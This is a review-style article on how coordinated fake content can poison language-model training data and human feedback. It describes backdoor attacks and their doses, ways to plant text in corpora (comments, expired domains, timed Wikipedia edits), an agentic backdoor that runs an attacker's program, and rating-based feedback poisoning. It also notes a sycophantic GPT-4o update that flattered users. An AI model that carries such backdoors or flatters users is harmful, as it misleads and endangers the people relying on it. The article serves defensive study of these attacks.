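# Coordinated fake content as a poisoning threat to AI training data and human feedback

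## Where AI training depends on text and ratings from strangers

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting which words are likely to come next. It learns to do this from a pretraining corpus, a very large body of text mostly from the public web. Developers then adjust the model with preference data, records of which answers people liked or preferred. Most of the people who wrote the text or gave the preferences are strangers to the developer. Poisoning means planting material among their contributions to change how the trained model behaves.

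In a coordinated campaign, one party controls many pages, accounts or ratings that look independent. Repetition increases influence in training, so a claim that appears on a thousand sites, or an answer that a thousand accounts liked, affects a model more than a single instance would, even if one person is responsible for all of them.

### Campaigns, lone liars, spam and honest agreement

Most work on defining coordination comes from researchers who study social media. In *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior*, Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues (2024) reviewed 125 papers and broke coordination down into actors, actions and intent. They treat authenticity separately, and call coordination inauthentic when the actors misrepresent who they are. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) accordingly classes a person who runs a single fake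 account as inauthentic but uncoordinated. Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* policy, which covers Facebook and Instagram, likewise requires a network of inauthentic accounts or pages controlled by the same person or people.

Honest people who agree can look much like a coordinated campaign. In June 2020, many teenagers organised on TikTok to reserve tickets for a Donald Trump rally in Tulsa that they did not plan to attend. Facebook's head of security said the company would not have acted against them, because they used no fake accounts and did not try to mislead Facebook's users. Mannocci and colleagues also cite sports fans who act together to support a team without agreeing on a plan. All of this appears in a server log as a burst of similar actions by many accounts. False names are not proof of a dishonest campaign either, since participants in the Arab Spring hid their identities to escape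 government surveillance.

Most detection methods look for similarity or synchrony between accounts. One definition in the survey refers to a "surprising lack of independence" among users, which comes closest to what matters for training data. Coordination is easier to detect than inauthenticity. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* describes good results at detecting coordination but only limited results at separating authentic from inauthentic groups.

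The fake reviews, planted articles and false ratings in a coordinated campaign work only if they pass for sincere. Ordinary spam doesn't have to, and readers recognise it at a glance. *Opinion Spam and Analysis* (Jindal and Liu, 2008) points out that web spammers fill pages with irrelevant words or links to climb search rankings, and that email spam is mostly unsolicited advertising.

### Text from the web

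EU law requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text. The sources include Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and pages that OpenAI's own crawler, GPTBot, collected. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for the model Claude Opus 5, also reports more than 10 trillion tokens and lists Common Crawl and Anthropic's own crawler, ClaudeBot, among the sources. Anyone who can put up a public website can make text available to these crawlers.

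Both companies remove duplicates and screen pages before training, so a page in the archive may never reach a model, and outsiders cannot tell which pages did. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, reviewed the published summaries in August 2026 and reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that most developers name Common Crawl without giving the version, and that none lists the specific sites it crawled. This makes it harder to audit a corpus for planted pages, and also leaves an attacker unsure whether the planting worked.

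A web page can also affect a chatbot's answers without being part of its training data. Many chatbots search the web when a user asks something, and the system gives the model the pages it finds along with the question, a process called retrieval. Text planted in those pages can change the answer without changing the model.

The remedies therefore differ for text a chatbot retrieves and text it was trained on. *Pravda in the pipeline*, an April 2026 study by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), makes this distinction when discussing the Pravda network, a collection of pro-Kremlin websites. A chatbot's operator can block a domain from retrieval, and the next answer will no longer draw on it. Text used in training has already changed the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and DFRLab regards a full retrain as the only fix. That is probably too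 strong, since developers can also correct a finished model with further training, but they would first have to know what needed correcting.

In retrieval, a planted page can have an effect as soon as a search engine lists it, and only a handful of other pages match the question. In pretraining, it can have no effect until the next training run, when it is one page among trillions of tokens. So when a chatbot with web search repeats a planted claim, that alone is no evidence that anyone has poisoned its training data.

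### Ratings and reward models

After pretraining, developers teach the model to behave as an assistant, a process described in OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). They first train the model on examples of good responses. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals rate each answer, and an update makes highly rated answers more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

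Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses ratings derived from human judgments. People cannot rate every answer in a training run, so developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number estimating how much people would like the answer. The reward model is trained on comparisons in which a rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks one.

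Turning such choices into scores is the job of the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each item a score *s* and sets the probability that a rater prefers A to B at

P(A over B) = e^s(A) / (e^s(A) + e^s(B))

Only the gap between the two scores matters. If raters choose A over B three times in four, the gap is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.10. If they choose B over C two times in three, the gap between B and C is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. The gap between A and C is the sum of these, 1.79, which predicts that raters would choose A over C six times in seven, although nobody has compared the two. A vote on one pair therefore also changes the predictions for other pairs.

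Fake ratings are added to the same sum as honest ones. Suppose 100 honest raters split evenly between A and B, so the gap between their scores is zero. Twenty fake ratings for A make the count 70 to 50 and raise the gap to 0.34, equivalent to a 58% preference for A. If 10,000 honest raters had split evenly, the same twenty ratings would move the gap by only 0.004. The size of a poisoning attack should therefore be stated both as a count and as a share of the data.

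Two other methods do without the separate reward model:

- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same pairs and the same formula. An answer's score is now a measure of how much more probable the model has come to find it than it did at the start of this training. Each pair pushes the probability of the preferred answer up relative to the rejected one.
- Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) needs no pairs. Each record is a single answer with a mark of good or bad, and training moves the model towards the good ones and away from the bad. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks already have this form.

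The training method affects where a defender can intervene. A developer who uses a reward model can test it for odd preferences before using it to train another model. DPO and KTO train the model directly on the feedback records, so any cleaning has to happen in the records themselves.

The ratings come from paid workers, who have to get past a platform's hiring, and from users, who need only an account. Anthropic engages paid workers through data-work platforms for tasks that include preference selection, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. It may also train on chats that users report through thumbs and feedback buttons, and on the chats of users who have allowed it. On the form, OpenAI answered "No" to the question about user interactions with GPT-6 Astra itself, which was to go on the EU market the next day, but "Yes" for its other products,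 naming ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex.

Users' clicks can change a deployed model's behaviour even when nobody coordinates them. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a main ChatGPT model at the time, trained partly on a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model became noticeably sycophantic, flattering users, validating their doubts and encouraging impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days. Its early assessment was that several changes had together weakened the primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Since the thumbs data was only one of those changes, the episode doesn't show how many coordinated clicks would have a similar effect.

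### Public leaderboards

Strangers also rank models in public. On Arena, the best-known site of this kind, a visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site then reveals the names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site computes the ranking with a Bradley-Terry model, counts only votes cast before the reveal, and lets visitors vote as often as they like. After each vote the site draws a new pair of models. Someone who wants to promote a particular model therefore has to wait for it to come up and then recognise it from its answer.

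The publicity from a high rank is reason enough to cheat, but votes can also affect how models are developed. Arena lets companies test unreleased models under codenames and shares conversation data with them. Arena, then called LMArena, told visitors that their preferences "have already changed how models are trained". A false vote can therefore distort the public ranking and also affect a model if a developer trains on it.

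### Fake reviews and Sybil accounts

Shopping and review sites faced this problem well before AI developers did. Like a thumbs-up, a product review comes from an account that is easy to open, records an opinion that nobody can check, and has influence by adding to a total. When Jindal and Liu published their study of untruthful reviews in 2008, they knew of no earlier one. They collected 5.8 million Amazon reviews by 2.14 million reviewers. After reading many of them, they found that they could not reliably identify the fakes by reading. Instead, they treated near-identical reviews as almost certainly fake if they came from different accounts, or from one account on different products. 68% of the reviewers had written only one review, so there was often little evidence to judge by.

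Research on fake accounts began with computer networks. In 2002, Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* gave that name to one party forging multiple identities. Douceur was concerned with peer-to-peer systems, which give the same task to several machines so that one bad machine cannot spoil the result. This protection fails if the machines are really one. He argued that such attacks are practically always possible without a central authority to vouch for identities. A developer who pools ratings from many users relies on the same kind of redundancy. In this setting, a Sybil account is one of several identities that one party controls and presents as separate people.

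### How to judge a detector

Both fields describe detectors with a few standard measures. Recall is the share of fake accounts that the detector flags. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are fake. The false-alarm rate is the share of genuine accounts that the detector flags.

Many detectors give each account a suspicion score and leave the operator to choose the cut-off. The area under the curve (AUC) summarises performance across all cut-offs. It is the probability that a randomly chosen fake scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine item, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. *What Yelp Fake Review Filter Might Be Doing?* (Mukherjee, Venkataraman and colleagues, 2013) cites an AUC of 0.78 for Jindal and Liu's method, which means the method scored the fake higher in 78% of such pairs.

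None of these figures except precision depends on how rare the fakes are, and a detector with good recall and few false alarms can still be wrong about most of the accounts it flags. Take 100,000 accounts, of which 1,000 are fake, and a detector with 90% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|--|--|--|--|
| Fake accounts | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Genuine accounts | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
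| All accounts | 5,850 | 94,150 | 100,000 |

Only 900 of the 5,850 flagged accounts are fake, a precision of about 15%. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.9% for half of the flagged accounts to be fake. If 14% of all accounts were fake instead of 1%, the original detector would have a precision of about 75%.

Published results are open to the same distortion. Mukherjee and colleagues trained classifiers on the wording of Chicago hotel reviews from Yelp, 14% of which Yelp's filter had marked as fake. Their F1 score, an average of precision and recall that sits close to the lower of the two, was about 69% on a test set with equal numbers of fake and genuine reviews, but 32% at the natural proportion. They note that lopsided data often produces poor models, but even an equally good model would score only about 33% when fakes are that rare. The labels also came from Yelp's filter,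 so the scores measure agreement with that filter, whose accuracy nobody outside the company could check directly.

The harm from low precision depends on what happens to flagged accounts. A site that banned all 5,850 accounts in the example would remove 4,950 genuine people. A developer who only left their ratings out of training would lose 5% of the genuine accounts and cut the fake share from 1% to about 0.1%. That is worthwhile unless the wrongly flagged people have something in common, such as a language or an unpopular opinion, which would then be less represented in the training data.

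## How planted web pages reach a pretraining corpus and what they change

A model can train on a planted page only after three steps that the planter doesn't control: a crawler downloads the page, a program extracts its text, and the text passes the developer's filters.

### From publication to training

Site owners have some influence over the first step. A file called robots.txt lists the parts of a site that crawlers may visit, and a sitemap lists the site's pages. Many owners use robots.txt to keep crawlers out. The operators of the Pravda network set up both files in a way that makes their sites easy to copy, and DFRLab considers this part of the reason Common Crawl holds so many Pravda articles.

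Common Crawl's bot saves the HTML that a server sends but does not run the scripts in it, so the archive misses any text that a page loads with JavaScript. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that this makes automated web advertising unusable for poisoning. Reader comments can still reach the archive because most sites include them in the HTML.

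Graf and colleagues estimated how often a planted comment would end up in a corpus. To avoid harming real sites, they used saved pages from a Common Crawl release instead of posting comments online. They scanned 181,857 pages for comment sections and replaced the comments they found with planted questions and answers averaging 37.5 words. Then they ran the pages through the extraction and filtering tools behind Dolma 3, an open pretraining corpus.

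| Step | Share that passes, of those that reached the step |
|--|--|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| The comment survives text extraction | 71.9% |
| The page passes the rule-based filters | 28.8% |
| The page passes the language filter | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |
| All steps together | 0.13% |

The rule-based filters drop pages that are on blocklists, have an unsuitable length, or contain too much repetition or too many symbols. The language filter keeps pages that are probably in English, and a classifier then scores the quality of the remaining pages. Each of these steps judges the whole page, so a planted comment passes or fails along with the article above it. Pages with genuine comments survived the filters at a similar rate, 7.2% against 5.5%. Deduplication made no difference, presumably because it looked for copies of whole documents and each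 comment sat on a different page.

The 0.13% is an average over random pages. Someone who skipped every page without a comment section would get about 4% of their comments into the corpus. But many sites moderate comments or require a login, and the estimate assumes that the crawler comes back after the comment appears. Private developers may also filter differently from Dolma 3.

Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. In a test by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed planted gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of planted claims. Fluent false statements are therefore more likely to survive rewriting than the strange-looking text that many poisoning experiments use.

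### Expired domains and timed edits

An earlier paper, *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023), described two routes by which planted content was almost certain to reach a training dataset.

The first attack exploited datasets that list web addresses, mostly for images with captions, instead of storing the content itself. Anyone who uses such a dataset has to download the images from those addresses. When a domain on the list expires, a stranger can buy it and put something else at the same address. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the images in either of two such datasets, LAION-400M or COYO-700M. Carlini and colleagues bought a few expired domains, served no images from them, and logged the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They looked for signs that somebody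 had already carried out this attack and found none.

The second route was Wikipedia. Its volunteers revert most vandalism within minutes, but developers train on snapshots, which Wikipedia made twice a month by copying articles in a predictable order. An edit made just before an article was copied would remain in the snapshot even if a volunteer reverted it soon afterwards. From 18 months of edit records, Carlini and colleagues calculated that well-timed edits could have reached 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. They made no edits and expected that bans and limits on rapid editing would keep a real attacker below that figure. Of 35 Wikipedias in other languages, 22 were easier to poison than the English one, partly because smaller sites take less time to copy and their schedules are easier to predict.

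Both problems had remedies. Six of the image datasets began to publish a cryptographic hash for each image, a short code that changes if the file changes, so that anyone downloading the images can discard replacements. This check also rejects harmless changes, because honest sites resize and re-encode their pictures. Of the 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the original file. For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues proposed copying articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back for a day so that it could include volunteers' corrections.

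Neither remedy works for Common Crawl. The web has no original version to compare a page with, nobody reviews changes, and a legitimate page may change completely between two visits.

### How many documents a backdoor needs

Planted text that reaches the corpus matters only if it changes the model. Most experiments on this have studied backdoors, which are planted behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase. The dose is the number of planted documents, which can also be given as a share of the corpus.

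*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attack's success depends on the share of poisoned documents in the corpus, which would make large models hard to poison because their corpora are so large. The team, which included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model got about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for using computing power efficiently. The team also trained the two smaller models on half and on double that amount, so the corpora ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 planted documents into each corpus at random positions and ran every combination three times, which made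 72 models.

A planted document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then gibberish. The attack was meant to make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared and behave normally otherwise. The team had the models continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the results. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and gibberish scores very high. The team counted a rise of more than 50 as success.

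The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the corpus for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one. Training the largest model on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest did not protect it.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a different behaviour. They took an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, resumed its training from the halfway point, and planted examples that taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the planted share between 0.1% and 5%. Success depended on how many planted examples the model had trained on, and hardly at all on how much clean text lay between them. The attack required more examples when many of them fell into the same batch,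 the group of texts used for a single update. The team suspects that success depends on the number of updates that include planted text. In a third set of experiments, they planted examples in the data for fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, and a hundredfold increase in clean data again made little difference.

The team then trained on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, and the language-switching backdoor's success rate fell slowly from nearly 100%. How fast it fell depended on how they had spread the planted examples earlier, but they had only three settings to compare and did not draw a general rule.

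They say they did not test whether a pretraining backdoor survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant, or whether more complicated behaviour takes more documents. The experiments also did not reach the scale of commercial training data. In the training summaries that EU law requires, OpenAI and Anthropic each report more than 10 trillion tokens of text, at least 38 times the largest corpus tested. If 250 documents were still enough at that scale, they would make up less than 0.000005% of the text.

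At the survival rates that Graf and colleagues measured, getting 250 comments into a corpus would take about 6,300 comments on pages that have a comment section, which automated posting could produce. But this comparison makes the attack look easier than it is, because the planted documents in the experiments by Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens, and a comment of 37.5 words has perhaps 50.

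#### Survival through later training

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tested whether backdoors survive later training. They trained models with between 604 million and 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were planted, then made them into assistants by training them on good answers and applying DPO. One backdoor produced gibberish, and after the later training some models still wrote gibberish in response to every prompt containing the trigger. Another, which also survived, made the model repeat the text it had been given, which could expose private instructions. A third, meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, did not survive. This is probably because safety training directly counters compliance with harmful requests, while nothing in the later training addressed the gibberish.

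Zhang and colleagues tried lower doses only for the gibberish backdoor. It clearly survived at 0.001% of the corpus, about a million tokens, but not at 0.0001%, about 100,000 tokens. This fits the later result, in which 100 documents (about 168,000 tokens) failed and 250 (about 420,000) succeeded.

A more harmful behaviour needs a larger dose of poisoned data. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then used clean data to turn them into agents that carry out tasks by issuing commands to a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent issue a command that downloads and runs an attacker's program. They gave the agent 32 attempts at each test prompt and counted the attack as successful on that prompt if any attempt contained the command.

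With 0.1% of the corpus planted, the largest model issued the command on 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was a kind of text that occurs naturally in users' requests, and on 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string. For the smallest model, the rates were 13.1% and 2.1% respectively, so the larger models were more vulnerable. Later training did little to weaken the backdoor. For the largest model and the natural trigger, success was 92.0% after the first stage and 92.7% at the end.

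Lower doses, which Hu and colleagues tested only with the rare string and the largest model, had far less effect. In a single training run for each dose, success fell from 20% at 0.1% to 0.8% at 0.01%, and was 1.4% at 0.0005%. The lowest dose was still 2,500 documents, ten times the number that reliably produced gibberish in the earlier study, yet even with 32 attempts the attacker had only a small chance of success. A complicated behaviour may therefore need far more than 250 documents, even if "a near-constant number" is enough for a simple one. Hu and colleagues kept the corpus at one size, so they could not tell whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the corpus matters more for this behaviour.

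Planted documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose worked much better than imitation chat transcripts, which reached only 3.2% with the natural trigger in the largest model. A filter for stray chat transcripts in web text would miss the more effective prose documents.

### Why a change of belief may need a different dose

A propagandist or an advertiser usually wants a model to give every user a slanted answer, without a trigger. There is good reason to expect that the amount of planted text needed for this follows a different rule from the amount needed for a triggered attack. A rare trigger appears only in the planted text, so every example of it trains the model toward the same behavior, and adding clean text to the corpus does not contradict those examples. But the effect of a planted claim about the world also depends on everything else in the corpus on the same subject.

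When measuring how planted pages change a model's beliefs about a subject, the most informative dose is probably the planted share of the text on that subject, which few experiments report. For example, 250 planted pages make up five-sixths of the pages on a subject if only 50 genuine pages discuss it, but 0.025% if a million do, even when the total corpus is the same size.

A study of medical misinformation by Alber and colleagues (2025) is consistent with this. According to a summary by NYU Langone, the researchers' own institution, they simulated an attack on the Pile, a popular training dataset, by adding machine-written falsehoods on medical topics. Corrupting 0.001% of the training data was enough to significantly raise the risk of harmful medical answers, though the falsehoods made up a much larger share of the data on the targeted topics. The usual medical benchmarks did not detect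 the poisoned models. The team also built a fact-checker that compares a model's answers with a database of established medical relationships, and it caught 91.9% of the harmful content. That figure is recall, so it doesn't show how many sound answers the checker would wrongly flag.

Zhang and colleagues tested belief change directly. They chose 50 pairs of products and 50 pairs of facts, such as whether Texas or California is larger, and planted answers that always favoured one side, which for the facts was always the wrong one. After later training, the poisoned models still preferred the planted answer more often than clean models did, for both products and facts. But they used 100 million tokens of planted text, or 0.1% of the pretraining data, and did not test a smaller amount. That is more than 200 times the amount of text in the 250 gibberish documents.

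Graf and colleagues planted text that favoured one of two rivals, such as Boeing over Airbus, in the training data of models with between 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters. They then measured how often each model assigned a higher probability to a statement favouring that rival than to the same statement with the names swapped. Models trained without the planted text did so about half the time. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, planted text raised that rate by 11.2 percentage points when it made up 0.001% of the training data, and by 19.0 points when it made up 0.1%.

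Each model read about 40 tokens per parameter, so the planted shares can be converted into counts:

| Parameters | Planted share | Planted tokens | Rise in preference |
|--|--|--|--|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 points |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 284,000 | 11.1 points |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 points |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 points |

Models that read similar numbers of planted tokens shifted by similar amounts, although the planted share of their training data differed tenfold. Share may have mattered little here because the rest of the corpus contained little to outweigh the planted answers, as the clean models' near lack of preference suggests. It could matter more on a question with a well-documented answer. An experiment could test this by holding the planted text fixed and varying the amount of genuine text on the subject.

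Graf and colleagues then trained the models on clean examples of good answers, and most of the shift disappeared in the larger ones. The 65-million-parameter model kept about 40% of the effect of the highest dose, but the two largest kept less than 15%. The remaining shift at 1.3 billion parameters was 2.3 to 3.3 points, depending on the dose. Zhang and colleagues, however, had found a lasting change in models up to 7 billion parameters. The two groups used different corpora, different later training and different numbers of questions, and nobody has yet worked out which of these explains the disagreement.

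Damage to a model's general quality is a separate matter again. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained matched models with and without a corrupted share ε of the training text and compared their perplexity on clean text. The relative increase, Δ, followed a power law:

Δ ≈ C × ε^a

The constants C and a varied with the size of the model and the length of training. A simple argument predicts that a should be 2. Training moves a model's parameters towards the point where its error is smallest. A small share ε of bad text shifts that point by a distance proportional to ε, and near a smooth minimum the error grows with the square of the distance. Halving the share would then cut the damage to a quarter.

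The measured exponents were not whole numbers, and Halder and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if the error depends smoothly enough on ε. Their explanation is that much of what a model learns comes from rare, extreme examples. Limiting the influence of such examples during training keeps out some of the poison but also loses some genuine information. The best compromise shifts with the amount of poison, which produces a fractional exponent.

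In this formula the damage shrinks towards zero as the share does, so a few hundred pages among billions would have no noticeable effect on general quality. This helps an attacker hide a backdoor. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard tests after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for a clean model, so a developer would not notice the poisoning from such scores.

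### Propaganda sites in Common Crawl

The best-documented attempts to influence models outside the laboratory come from state propaganda. The American Sunlight Project, which has investigated the Pravda network, uses the term "LLM grooming" for publishing large amounts of text online in the hope that language models will take it in.

According to DFRLab's April 2026 audit, Common Crawl's archive held 37 articles from Pravda's English-language site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. Common Crawl's monthly releases contain around 2 billion pages each, so even if all 40,000 articles were in one release, they would make up 0.002% of it. DFRLab expects this concentration of articles to skew future models' answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy, especially in languages with less text overall. It cites the finding that 250 documents can compromise a large model.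 However, those documents taught models to write gibberish after a trigger, so the finding is weak evidence of how many articles it takes to change an answer about Ukraine.

DFRLab then tested whether a model had learned any such material. It used Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model without the later training that makes an assistant, which simply continues whatever text it gets. The researchers gave it the opening of a known article and checked whether it would produce the rest. The results were mixed:

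- The model reproduced a January 2023 article from RT, the Russian state broadcaster, almost word for word. The article repeated a false claim about American biological laboratories in Ukraine, and Common Crawl had archived it at least 17 times that year.
- DFRLab could not get the model to reproduce text from Reliable Russian News, a site belonging to the Russian operation Doppelgänger, even though Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of its pages.
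- It had no success with articles from Glassbridge, a network of Chinese PR firms that distributes state media under other names. The sites load their articles with JavaScript, and the archived pages that DFRLab checked contained no article text.
- Paid press releases on Glassbridge sites do not depend on JavaScript. The model reproduced one of them almost word for word, an announcement of a Chinese state television documentary about the Iraq War.

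The model's training data ends in December 2023, before Pravda published most of its articles. The audit therefore shows that Pravda's text is in a widely used archive, but not whether any model has learned from it.

In the results on older material, near-perfect recall of the RT article is strong evidence that the model trained on it, probably on several copies, but those copies may have come from other sites that reprinted it. Recall also doesn't show that a model will present the article's claims as true. A model that has memorised a false story may also have been trained on many corrections, and a chatbot built from it could answer accurately. The failure to reproduce Doppelgänger's text doesn't prove that Meta filtered it out, since models memorise only a small part of their training data. Glassbridge is the clearest case, because DFRLab could see that the text was missing from the archived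 pages.

### Whether only a full retrain removes planted content

Further training can weaken or overwrite the effects of planted content even when it isn't aimed at that content, so DFRLab's claim that only a full retrain can fix a poisoned model does not hold as a general rule. Souly and colleagues found that clean training gradually weakened their language-switching backdoor. Ordinary safety training overwrote the harmful-compliance backdoor that Zhang and colleagues planted, and ordinary instruction training removed most of the brand preferences in Graf and colleagues' larger models.

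Other results support DFRLab's worry. The gibberish backdoor persisted through two stages of later training, and the agents' backdoor persisted through three with almost no weakening. Developers cannot rely on routine training to remove planted behaviour, especially when it is unrelated to what that training teaches.

Targeted correction works only on a known fault, and a developer who does not know a backdoor's trigger has nothing obvious to train against. Retraining from scratch would not help much either, because the planted documents would still be in the corpus and the developer would not know which ones to remove.

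### NewsGuard's 33% and the "data voids" reply

The most widely quoted figure about the Pravda network comes from NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. In March 2025 it reported that chatbots had repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time when asked about them. NewsGuard suggested that the network was planting falsehoods so that they would enter training data or appear in the search results chatbots use.

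Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) objected to both NewsGuard's method and its conclusion in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. NewsGuard had not published its full set of prompts or its rules for classifying answers. According to Alyukov and colleagues, it relied on obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters and did not separate answers that repeated a false claim from answers that flagged it as disinformation.

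Their own test used 13 prompts. Five came from NewsGuard's report, three asked about well-known claims that major news outlets had debunked, and five closely followed details that appeared only in Pravda stories. On 22 April 2025 they gave all 13 prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. They ran the test from Manchester and from Bern, using four separate instances of each chatbot in each city, and collected 416 answers.

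Only 21 answers, or 5%, supported a false claim. Gemini had the highest rate, at 13.5%. Thirty-four answers, or 8%, linked to a Pravda site, and nearly all of these came from Copilot. Four of the 34 used the link to support a false claim. Most of the others treated the claim with caution, but about a third presented Pravda as one side among conflicting reports, which gives it more credit than it deserves.

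Alyukov and colleagues rely mainly on which prompts led to Pravda links. Of the 34 links, 14 appeared in answers to NewsGuard's prompts and 20 in answers to the prompts modelled on Pravda stories. The three well-known claims produced none. The researchers conclude that the cause is a "data void", a subject on which reliable sources have published so little that a search finds mainly unreliable ones. They argue that successful grooming would have produced Pravda links across all kinds of questions.

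The 33% and 5% figures differ at least partly because the studies chose different questions and defined failure differently, but nobody can say how much each contributed without NewsGuard's full materials. The smaller study's 416 answers came from only 13 questions, each asked 32 times and all in English, so a few different questions could have changed the result considerably. Because the chatbots in both studies could search the web, neither figure measures poisoned training data.

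The two explanations also conflict less than the debate suggests. A campaign that wanted to influence chatbots with little effort would write about subjects that nobody else covers, because a few pages there face no competition. This would produce the same pattern that Alyukov and colleagues observed, and they accept that someone can create a data void deliberately. Their evidence is stronger on how far the influence reached in 2025, which was to narrow questions that few people would ask, than on whether anyone intended it.

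## How false feedback changes a model trained on user ratings

Preference datasets are tiny beside a pretraining corpus. The public ones that researchers use to study poisoning hold tens or hundreds of thousands of comparisons, so a few hundred false entries make up a far larger share than the same number of planted web pages would. What those entries can do depends on how much of each training example the attacker controls:

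- Labels only: the attacker picks the better of two answers but writes neither the prompt nor the answers. A paid rater is in this position if the platform supplies both.
- Prompts and labels: the attacker writes the prompt and rates what the model produces. Every chatbot user can do this, and so can paid raters whose job is to hold their own conversations with a model.
- Whole examples: the attacker writes the prompt, both answers and the label. This requires access to the dataset itself, for instance by publishing one that developers download.

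A campaign run through ordinary accounts controls its own prompts and labels. It has no influence on training rewarded by automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests, because those checks don't use user ratings.

### What users can teach a model with prompts and ratings

Users cannot write a model's answers, but they can prompt it to produce a false one and then reward it for doing so. In the method described in *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025), a study led from MIT, the user asks the model to choose at random between an ordinary answer and a false one, and gives a thumbs-up whenever it gives the false one. The false answer appeared in 43% of GPT-5's responses to this prompt, 47% of those from Qwen 2.5 7B, and 68% of those from Zephyr 7B, the open model used in the main experiments.

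Hillel and colleagues then simulated a feedback log by mixing such ratings with ordinary ones from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. They trained Zephyr on the mixture with KTO, which learns from single answers marked good or bad, and questioned the model without the random-choice request.

| Planted behaviour | False examples | Kind of test | Share of false answers |
|--|--|--|--|
| Belief in an invented animal | 200 of 2,000 | Multiple choice | 5% before, 51–65% after |
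| False financial news | 200 of 2,000 | Multiple choice | 34% before, 81% after |
| False financial news | 100 of 10,100 | Multiple choice | 34% before, 73% after |
| Insecure code | 200 of 2,000 | Open-ended | 60% after |
| Invented facts | 5,000 of 10,000 | Open-ended | 16% after |

For the invented animal, the model picked the false option 51% of the time when the attacker used only the random-choice request, and 65% of the time when the attacker also added the question that the model would later face. Each question had two options, so a model with no preference would score 50%. The model had therefore become indifferent in the first case and moderately preferred the falsehood in the second. Its score on a short test of general knowledge hardly changed.

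Results for invented facts were much weaker with open-ended questions, which are closer to how people use a chatbot. Hillel and colleagues tried datasets of 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 examples with 10%, 30% or 40% of them false, and in every case the model went back to its original answers. The planted claims appeared only when half of 10,000 examples were false, and then in 16% of answers. Hillel and colleagues call that experiment preliminary.

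Insecure code was the exception. With only 200 false examples, the attack taught the model to switch off the check that a website's security certificate is genuine in 60% of the programs it wrote. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to push a model towards something it has already learned than to make it assert something new. Plenty of real code switches off this check, whereas nothing in pretraining described the animal. A campaign that promotes an existing bad habit may therefore need far fewer ratings than one that spreads a new falsehood.

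The attack was considerably less effective because the attacker could only submit prompts and ratings. When the researchers put the false answers directly into the training data, at the same 10% share, the model chose the falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice questions and produced it in 93% of open-ended answers.

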